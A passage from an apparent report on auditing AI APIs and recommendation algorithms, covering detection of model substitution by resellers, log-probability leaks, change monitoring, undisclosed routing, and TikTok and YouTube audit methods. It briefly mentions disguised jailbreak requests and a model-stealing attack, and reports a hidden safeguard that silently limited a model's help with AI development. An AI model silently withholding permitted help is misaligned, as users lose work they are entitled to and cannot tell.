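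Now suppose the company sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model. The share of yeses becomes 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20, or 47 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 3. Random variation in a percentage shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests, so the auditor would need 100 times as many requests, or 2,500, to get evidence as strong as before.

Auditors can detect a substitute model more easily by looking for answers that the genuine model would almost never give. Suppose the genuine model gives a certain kind of answer once in a thousand requests, and a cheaper substitute does so 30 per cent of the time. In 200 requests, an auditor would expect 0.2 such answers from a service that always uses the genuine model, and about 6 from one that uses the substitute for a tenth of its answers.

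Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test on this principle. They run the advertised model on their own computer and measure how surprising it finds each answer. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high values. Each answer's score is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the expected surprise and the standard deviation are those for tokens the model picks itself. A score above 3 is therefore rare if the advertised model wrote the answer.

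An honest company can also produce surprising answers. It may use a different temperature, add its own instructions to each prompt, or penalize repetition. These choices tend to affect all the answers, whereas partial substitution affects only some. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3.

To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and chose a number high enough to cover them all. For short answers from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was seven in 200. If they had left out the configurations with repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer 27 per cent of the time.

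Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that, judging by their documentation and a short check, appeared to serve the model they advertised. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9 per cent, within the 10 per cent limit the researchers had set. They then simulated services that replaced a tenth of their answers with those of a substitute model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length.

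The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one of the 16 combinations, the test almost never detected it, and replacing a quarter of the answers raised the detection rate to only 7 per cent. The simulations may also be easier than real cases, because the genuine answers came from the researchers' own copy of the model rather than from a commercial service with unknown settings.

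Both older tests detected nothing on short answers when Mei and colleagues adapted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Fang and colleagues had earlier run Gao and colleagues' test on genuine models with various instructions, temperatures and added documents, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. The two results are compatible because the test looks for any difference in the answers, and a new instruction changes them. If the auditor raises the threshold far enough to ignore such changes, the test no longer detects a small amount of substitution.

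### Models nobody can download

Zhu's and Mei's tests both need a copy of the model's weights, so they can't check Claude or GPT-5. For these models, the only trusted reference is the developer's API. Fang and colleagues compare a reseller's answers with those from the official API, using questions at the edge of what the model knows.

Outsiders can tell models apart by asking questions that one model answers consistently but other models often answer differently. These questions should be about moderately obscure facts. Most models give the same answers about well-known facts, and if a fact is too obscure, even the same model gives a different answer each time. A wrong date that one model always gives can identify it as well as a correct one.

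The auditor collects questions, mostly about numerical facts, and keeps those the official service answers consistently. The auditor then asks the official service the same questions again to measure how often its answers change, and tests whether a reseller's answers differ from the original ones significantly more often. Fang and colleagues had 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6. The official service's new answers differed from its original ones on 4.3 per cent of them, while answers from one reseller's "Claude Opus 4.6" differed 47.9 per cent of the time.

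In controlled trials with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model, or in another 28 on a larger set of models, including some newer ones. However, 44 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent. The method also needs substitution to be fairly frequent. To reach 95 per cent power with two rounds of questions, it needed a reseller to send 15 to 34 per cent of requests to a budget model, or 22 to 55 per cent to a model of similar class.

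Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, so the evidence against them is weaker. None of the six endpoints advertised as GPT-5.4 was flagged. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, the audit flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one.

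### Resellers in academic research

Some researchers use unofficial resellers because official APIs are expensive or unavailable in their countries. OpenAI, for example, doesn't offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these resellers "shadow APIs" and traces their use through the code that researchers publish with their papers. Among 92 projects from two major conferences that called language model APIs, 21 used a shadow API. By tracing the services' addresses to other projects, Zhang and colleagues identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the 17.

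Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. They used LLMmap, a tool that helps to identify models by their output fingerprints, the patterns in their answers. It sends fixed questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent), the closest match was not the advertised model.

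| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

Some of these matches are hard to believe. A reseller trying to save money has little reason to serve GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini. The endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, did only 2 to 8 percentage points worse than the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, scored 3 per cent on that exam when Zhang and colleagues tested it, so GLM-4-9B could hardly have come so close to GPT-5. The tool can only return models that are in its database, so it may have returned the nearest of several poor matches.

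Studies also disagree about the tool's error rate. In a controlled trial, Zhang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest cases, which would mean fewer than one false alarm among 24 endpoints. But Fang and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine models. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight false alarms, and the 11 mismatches would be much weaker evidence.

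Other tests support some of the mismatches. Three endpoints sold DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that works through problems before answering, but two of them resembled DeepSeek-Chat, which skips that step. One of those two was also 39 points less accurate than the official service on the mathematics exam. Substituting a cheaper model would explain both findings.

The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's API and about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or sharply reduced. They couldn't confirm this, but the similar scores suggest a common cause.

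Research on AI safety can go wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests disguised to get past the models' safeguards and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. With one technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through the resellers. A researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Google's model was safer than it was.

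Customers can't rely on price to tell which model is answering. One reseller charged about seven times the official rate for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its endpoint matched a different model. Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, though a sample that small could easily miss one. Fang and colleagues compared cheap and expensive versions on the same platform, and their results suggest that price sometimes does matter.

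None of this proves that a reseller meant to deceive anyone, because it may have bought access from another reseller and been misled. Passing every test doesn't prove honesty either, because a model trained to imitate another closely enough could in principle pass both the fingerprint check and the equality test. A service may also change after the audit. Stronger proof would need the provider's cooperation. For instance, the provider could run the model on secure hardware that certifies which software is running.

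### What log-probabilities once revealed

Some APIs used to give outsiders much better evidence than text. With each answer, they returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to possible next tokens. In 2024, two research teams showed that outsiders could work out part of a model's internal design from these numbers.

Before a language model picks a token, it summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The final layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A model might have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 scores. The scores therefore can't vary freely, and the number of independent ways they vary reveals the width.

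Suppose a model has a width of one and a vocabulary of three words. Its three scores can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, but a single number determines all three, so every point the model can produce lies on one line. Another model would almost certainly have a different line. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) call the equivalent of this line in a full-sized model its "signature", because it can show which model produced a set of probabilities.

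*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's width was about 4,096. OpenAI had not published these figures, which matter commercially because wider models usually have more parameters.

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a security flaw and reported it to the affected companies. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive to use. Finlayson and colleagues thought companies might do better to leave such access open, because customers who can check a model's signature have more reason to trust the company selling it.

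## Can outsiders tell when a service has been changed?

A company can change a service without renaming it, so the result of a test to identify the model can soon be out of date. When users complain that a model has "got worse", the company may have put a new model behind the old name, the same model may be running on faulty or wrongly configured servers, or the company may be automatically sending some requests to another model (routing). A new model usually changes every user's answers at once, whereas a fault may come and go, and routing often depends on what the user asks.

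### A changed habit or a lost ability?

In the first half of 2023, many users became convinced that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions that OpenAI released in March and June. One test asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version answered 97.6 per cent correctly and the June version 2.4 per cent, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

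But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both versions were guessing and only the preferred guess had changed. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly retrain models in ways that alter behaviour but leave most capabilities intact.

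Chen and colleagues also reported that the model had become worse at programming, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected to that test too. It failed any answer that would not run exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct, and the June version added text around its code.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested both prime and composite numbers. Accuracy still fell, from 84 per cent to 51 per cent, which is about chance level. The drop is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the versions were equally bad, but the choice of numbers may explain it. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with any factor below 30, while the revised test included numbers like 16,450, which is obviously even. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost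 accuracy, but software that relied on the old prompt would still have been affected.

OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study could not reveal a secret change. Narayanan and Kapoor add that Zaharia confirmed the researchers were not alleging that OpenAI had deliberately degraded the service.

### Watching a single token

To catch an unannounced change, an auditor has to send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the new answers with the old. Full benchmarks are expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

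Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that still return log-probabilities. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly even between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches, so the researchers average them over many requests and calculate

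S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

where a₁ is the first token's average log-probability in the earlier period, b₁ is its average in the later one, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 one day and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 the next. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. Whether that is large depends on how much S normally varies at that endpoint.

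The researchers compared log-probability tracking with a set of algebra questions and Gao and colleagues' equality test on 290 altered copies of five open models. Some alterations were as small as one step of fine-tuning, meaning further training on a single conversation. They scored each method by how often it rated a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878, and the equality test 0.670. The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the equality test.

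An hourly test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year at each endpoint. To limit these, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, fewer than one per endpoint per year.

Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real. The researchers asked some of the companies about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

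Even a correct alarm shows only that the output has changed. At one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted numbers into text. An alarm also can't show whether answers have become better or worse, or whether the model is now more willing to help with something dangerous. It does give anyone who tested the model's safety a reason to test again.

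The intent behind a change is equally hard to infer. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third, but a monitor could not have told sabotage from a mistake.

### Prompts with two tied answers

Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints researchers checked on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response.

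A model gives every token a score, z, and the chance that it picks token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and all others are far behind. Each of the two then appears half the time. Now suppose a small change to the model raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises only from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which would take a huge number of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other, so the model gives practically the same answer every time.

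To find border inputs, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They found at least one border input at 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. They then monitor five of these prompts, sending each one three times per round. Even if the model hasn't changed, three answers to a prompt with a two-way tie will all match by luck a quarter of the time, so a single prompt would be an unreliable sign of change. All five would match by luck in only about one round in a thousand.

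In laboratory tests, the method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. It scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at the same cost.

The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of Together AI, which hosts open models, confirmed one of them. On 29 January the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Customers who read the changelog could have known about this. Two of the other changes may have been similar swaps by other companies.

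### When the complaints were right

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had deteriorated. Anthropic confirmed the decline in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which attributes it to three bugs. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8 per cent of that model's requests at first and 16 per cent at its peak. Another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder.

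About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one request sent to the wrong server. Their later requests tended to go to the same server, so some users could get a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

Monitoring with fixed prompts could easily have missed this bug. An auditor who sent one request an hour would have reached the wrong server about once every five days while the bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests. At the peak rate, this would have happened about four times a day, and averaging those results with the day's 20 normal ones would have made the bug harder to detect.

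The users were right that something had changed, but their complaints could not show why. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The bugs it described are a plausible explanation, but a company that deliberately weakened its model at busy times could have prompted similar complaints.

Complaints about Claude Code returned in early 2026. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 sessions with the tool, and InfoQ (2026) compares the audit with Anthropic's later explanation. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning, which seemed to be a clue, but Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that this changed only the display and not how much the model reasoned.

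Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that quality had fallen. On 4 March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug made Claude repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and on 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. All three changes were in the products built around the model. Anthropic said its API was unaffected, so a monitor that used the API would not have detected them.

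An outside tracker run by Marginlab tests Claude Code itself on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the success rate has to move by about 13.8 percentage points in one day to count as significant, while over four weeks, or 1,400 tasks, a change of 2.3 points is enough. When Anthropic investigated the instruction to keep answers short, one of its evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop. The instruction was in use for only four days, or about 200 of Marginlab's tasks. The threshold for that many tasks would be about 7 points, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3 per cent drop. Anthropic's own tests before release had also missed it, and the company said users' reports helped it find the problems.

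### Requests sent to another model

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users found that some of their messages were going to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, dates the discovery to 27 September and attributes it to telemetry, the technical data an app exchanges with its servers.

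Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, soon confirmed the routing in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said the system could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. OpenAI had announced the plan, but Turley described a broader category than acute distress, and ChatGPT did not automatically notify users of each switch. ChatGPT later began adding a note to some rerouted replies.

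TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that some subscribers accused OpenAI of switching them to "inferior models". The label proved that a switch had happened, but not that the replacement was worse. OpenAI said it handled sensitive conversations with extra care. To check that claim, an auditor would have to send the same sensitive messages to both models and compare the safety and usefulness of the answers.

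A similar clue exposed routing in OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. In February 2026, a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex noticed slower, different answers, turned on the tool's logs and saw GPT-5.2 listed instead, according to *Ask HN* (2026). OpenAI was rerouting requests that its automated classifiers had flagged as possible cyberattacks. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by April, Codex showed a notice when this happened and the API's logs named the replacement model. He adds that ordinary programming often triggered the switch. Checking a model name in a log is much quicker than running a statistical test, but the name is useful only if the operator reports it accurately.

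Anthropic disclosed a fallback of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Requests flagged as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that it would tell users each time.

Outside testers measured very different rates. Artificial Analysis (2026), which had early access from Anthropic, recorded a fallback on about 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and on 2 per cent of the office tasks within that index. These results don't contradict Anthropic's figure, because a benchmark with many science questions doesn't represent ordinary sessions.

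The fallback also makes the model's test scores hard to interpret. Vals AI, another testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. So Opus supplied correct answers to about 38 per cent of the questions. The higher score reflects what a customer with the fallback turned on would receive, but not what Fable could do alone.

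Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard, invisible to users, that limited its usefulness for building advanced language models. Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page technical document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. Without that document, an auditor would have had to guess which topic to test and then tell a deliberately limited answer from an ordinary bad one.

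## How far can the findings be trusted?

A finding from an outside audit can fail in four ways. Another team may repeat the audit and get a different result. The result may hold for test accounts but not for real users. The software that sorted the posts or answers into categories may have made mistakes. And a real difference may have a cause other than the one the auditor suspects. Avoiding one of these problems doesn't help much with the others. For example, anyone could have repeated the test that gave GPT-4 only prime numbers, but they would again have mistaken a change in how the model usually answered for a loss of ability.

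### Repeating the TikTok audits

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits. The attempt took about nine person-months at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava.

Boeker and Urman's 2022 audit tested how location, viewing time, likes and follows shape a TikTok feed. Their published code lacked essential parts, including its database description, which the KInIT team had to reconstruct. The original accounts also looked for videos about a sports event that was long over by the time the KInIT team set up new accounts, so the new accounts needed other interests.

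Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used both fake accounts and records from real users. They estimated that TikTok chose 30 to 50 per cent of its recommendations to match a user's interests. Their paper linked to their code, but the KInIT team could not find or open the code. The team borrowed only a measure of video similarity from a third study, by Mousavi and colleagues.

The papers also left out details that could affect the results, such as how long an account should watch a video. In some set-ups, accounts watched a smaller share of each video on their chosen topic than of other videos, which may have had the opposite effect on TikTok's recommendations from the one the researchers intended.

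TikTok had changed as well. About one recommendation in 20 was now a livestream and one in four was an advertisement. TikTok's web page code changed several times during the project, and even a trivial change can stop an audit. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* gives the example of a program that can't find a cookie button once its label changes from "Allow All" to "Accept". TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team could not run the audit there.

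Mosnar and colleagues therefore rewrote the software and ran their own version in January and February 2025. They used pairs of accounts, with up to 1,000 videos per account over four sessions. One account in each pair behaved normally, and the other differed in one respect, such as liking certain videos.

Boeker and Urman found that following creators affected the feed most, but in the new audit viewing time had the strongest effect. The evidence for the new result is weak, because most tests ran only once and longer viewing reduced the similarity between paired feeds by only about one to two percentage points.

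The reversal may not reflect a change in how TikTok ranks videos. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the team requested the data TikTok held about the audit's accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Likes and follows were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, but not for those that used the phone app. TikTok's recommendation system may therefore have ignored many of the actions the audit was meant to test. Kaplan and colleagues note that Boeker and Urman had also mainly studied the website. Since that earlier study found a strong effect of following, the website probably did register follows at the time.

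Even two accounts that behave identically see different videos, so auditors need to measure how much their feeds differ. Mosnar and colleagues found that the feeds of two such accounts were 10 per cent similar, compared with 35 per cent in the 2022 study. They take this as a sign that recommendations have become more varied. But their paper also reports similarities of between 25 and 38 per cent for comparable American accounts, so the size of the change is unclear.

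One earlier result did hold up. About 36 per cent of the videos matched the accounts' interests, which is within Vombatkere and colleagues' range.

Bulk collection can also be hard to repeat. In *Forgetful by design?* (2025), Rieder, Padilla and Coromina ran the same eleven searches every week for six months through YouTube's interface for researchers and developers. As time passed, they could retrieve fewer videos from a given period. A team that repeats someone else's collection months later may therefore get a smaller set, even with exactly the same searches.

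KInIT's later work shows how hard it is to compare audits from different years. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave four accounts an equal interest in videos for and against right-wing American politics. Over nine days in January 2026, TikTok mostly showed the accounts videos against those politics. On a scale from +1 (all in favour) to −1 (all against), the feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. If the scale is linear, opposing videos rose from about 85 to 90 per cent of the total.

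This looks like the reverse of the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2024, but both results could be correct. By January 2026 a Republican president was in office, and critics of the government may have been posting more. Pecher and colleagues' accounts also liked and bookmarked videos, whereas those in the 2024 audit only watched them. Four accounts are also a small sample for any claim about TikTok. An earlier stage of the same study used eight accounts that each showed interest in only one side, and it found no significant difference in how TikTok treated the two sides.

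To make audits easier to repeat, KInIT separated the description of an audit from the code that operates the website. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) explains that when a platform changes, programmers can update the code and keep the same description. That solves the problem of the cookie button, but it doesn't show whether a new result comes from a change in the ranking or in what people post. To separate those, an auditor would need a record of the videos available at each date, not just the ones TikTok recommended.

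### One platform, opposite conclusions

For years, some studies found that YouTube's recommendations led towards extreme videos, while others found that they led back to popular, mainstream ones. In *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023) tested whether the auditors' choices could produce such contradictions.

Chandio and colleagues prepared two viewing histories of 32 videos each. One contained fringe videos, such as arguments that the Earth is flat, averaging 25,000 views. The other contained mainstream videos on the same topics, averaging 5.9 million views. They also chose two videos from which the accounts would start following recommendations, an obscure one about illegal immigration and a popular one about Will Smith slapping Chris Rock.

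Each trail was ten steps long. Even identical accounts get different recommendations, so the researchers ran several copies of each set-up at the same time. They counted a setting as having an effect only if recommendations differed more between accounts with different settings than between accounts with the same settings.

The single starting video affected the popularity of the recommendations more than the account's whole history did. For accounts with the fringe history, the recommended videos averaged 4.9 million views after the popular start and 1.7 million after the obscure one. Across all the experiments, average views also fell from 13.7 million for the first recommendations to 6.0 million for those at the tenth step. Depending on how many steps they recorded, researchers could report either that YouTube favours popular videos or that it drifts towards obscure ones.

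Chandio and colleagues also found that some choices made no significant difference, such as whether an account watched all or only part of each video in its history. They suggest that auditors can save money by watching less. But these comparisons used only four sets of recommendations per setting, so they could easily have missed an effect. For watching half of each video versus a quarter, the 95 per cent interval for the effect on popularity ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views. That interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the starting video's, which was 1.5 million views for accounts with the mainstream history and 2.9 million for those with the fringe one.

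The study measured popularity, variety of channels and similarity of topics, but not extremism. Its topic measure couldn't distinguish a video against vaccines from one that defends them. The study therefore offers a plausible explanation for the contradictory findings about extreme videos but doesn't test that explanation directly.

On a real platform, auditors can't check their results against the correct answer, because only the operator has the full data. *Auditing the audits*, a 2024 study, avoided this problem by simulating a platform like Twitter. The researchers trained a model to predict likes and retweets, using records of 16.7 million tweets that volunteers had seen. They then ranked tweets for 6,363 simulated users, who were based on real accounts from French political Twitter, and compared the ranked feeds with feeds that showed the newest tweets first.

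Fake accounts that follow few others would understate how much ranking changes the age of the tweets users see, because the ranking has fewer tweets to choose from. In the simulation, fake accounts following between 10 and 100 others would see tweets with a median age of 2.8 hours in the newest-first feed and 4.8 hours in the ranked feed, a gap of two hours. When accounts followed a realistic number of others, the median ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours, a gap of about 3.7 hours. One real Twitter audit in 2020 used accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, while three-quarters of Twitter users followed more than 150.

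Short sessions had the opposite effect. If an auditor collected only the top ten tweets, ranking would appear to reduce the diversity of authors by 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for sessions of realistic length. The two errors could partly cancel out in an audit with few friends and short sessions, but the auditor could not tell whether they had.

The choice of measure can change the direction of a result. Among far-left users in the simulation, the number who saw at least one tweet from MPs of La France Insoumise, a far-left party, was 10 per cent lower with ranking. But the total number of times these users saw such tweets was 34 per cent higher, because those who saw any saw more of them on average.

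Mosnar and colleagues had a similar problem on TikTok, where location mattered by two measures of similarity but seemed far more important by the stricter one. By the strict measure of shared hashtags, accounts in most of the other countries were about a tenth as similar to American accounts as the American accounts were to each other. When the researchers instead counted two videos as fully alike if they had any hashtag in common, similarity was about 65 per cent between accounts in different countries and 80 to 90 per cent among the American accounts.

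### Checking against real users

Even well-designed fake accounts are simpler than people. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), KInIT's audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, collected its main data over ten days in one location, from new accounts with one interest each. The researchers acknowledge that real teenagers have several interests and that TikTok's recommendations may differ for older accounts. They still consider their findings generalisable to other topics and locations, but this design doesn't support that conclusion.

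Data donation starts from what real people saw, so it can also show how unrealistic a script is. Mosnar and colleagues' standard accounts watched every video to the end, up to a two-minute limit, but Zannettou and colleagues (2024) found from donated TikTok histories that people leave most videos unfinished.

People who volunteer their data may not be typical. The browser extension that supplied data for the simulated Twitter had 2,258 installations but only 739 active Twitter users. Collecting this data is also costly and intrusive. Volunteers choose what to follow and watch, so confounding remains a problem.

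Researchers can combine the two methods by giving fake accounts the histories of real people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) took viewing records from the audience-measurement company Nielsen and had automated accounts watch the same videos, each for half as long as the person had. Such an account can then follow YouTube's recommendations. Comparing what it watches with what the person watched next helps separate the influence of the recommendations from the person's own preferences.

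According to *Auditing the audits*, this research and another study based on real browsing indicate that YouTube's recommendations are not the main reason people watch ideologically extreme videos. This is compatible with Haroon and colleagues' finding that recommendations became slightly more problematic as their fake accounts followed them from video to video. Recommendations may become more extreme for someone who always accepts them, as those accounts did, and still account for little of what most people watch.

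The study with Nielsen data used more than 150 accounts and cleared their histories between experiments to reuse them. Chandio and colleagues found that clearing a history removed at least some of its influence. They did not establish that a cleared account is equivalent to a new one, so traces of earlier experiments may remain.

An experiment on real users avoids both scripted behaviour and the lack of control in donated data. In a study with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook users from the ranked feed to one showing the newest posts first. The switched users used Facebook less and saw more political content, including more from mixed and moderate sources. Twitter's own researchers had earlier drawn on an experiment with nearly two million users, but both studies needed the cooperation of the company being studied.

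Audits that use different methods sometimes agree. Studies based on volunteers' records found that Twitter's ranking amplified toxic and divisive tweets, and Morosini and colleagues later found the same pattern on X with fake accounts. The volunteers may have been unrepresentative and the fake accounts may have behaved unrealistically, but these two errors are unlikely to produce the same result. The agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the same finding from a second audit with the same kind of account would be. It doesn't show that the effect is equally large for everyone.

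### When the labels are wrong

Most large audits rely on software to label what they collect, because there is too much for people to read. The software's mistakes can hide a real difference between two groups of accounts or create a false one.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of a feed is political. Let p be the true share, s the share of political videos that the software correctly flags, and f the share of other videos that it wrongly flags. Then

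measured share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

If 30 per cent of one group's videos are political and 20 per cent of the other's, the true gap is ten points. Software that catches 90 per cent of political videos and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest would measure shares of 34 and 26 per cent, a gap of only eight points. When the error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap is always the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

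Now suppose that political videos make up 20 per cent of both feeds, but the second group sees more satire, which the software often mistakes for political content. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of the political videos in both feeds, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the first group's non-political videos and 15 per cent of the second's. The measured shares are 22 and 30 per cent, so the audit reports an eight-point gap that doesn't exist.

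Something similar nearly happened in KInIT's advertising audit. The team used an AI model to classify each video from three images, both as an advertisement or not and by type of advertisement. Two researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the model often struggled with the feeds of the two accounts interested in politics. Those feeds were full of AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics, which even people found hard to classify, so the team dropped politics from the analysis.

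For the other topics, the two researchers checked 113 videos. One judged the model right about the type of advertisement in 90.3 per cent of cases and the other in 88.5 per cent. They found no pattern in the mistakes, but 113 videos from six accounts is about 19 per account, too few to rule out a moderate difference in error rates between minors and adults. KInIT also argues that large audits suppress the effect of random labelling errors. A larger audit does reduce chance variation, but it can't restore the two points lost in the first example above.

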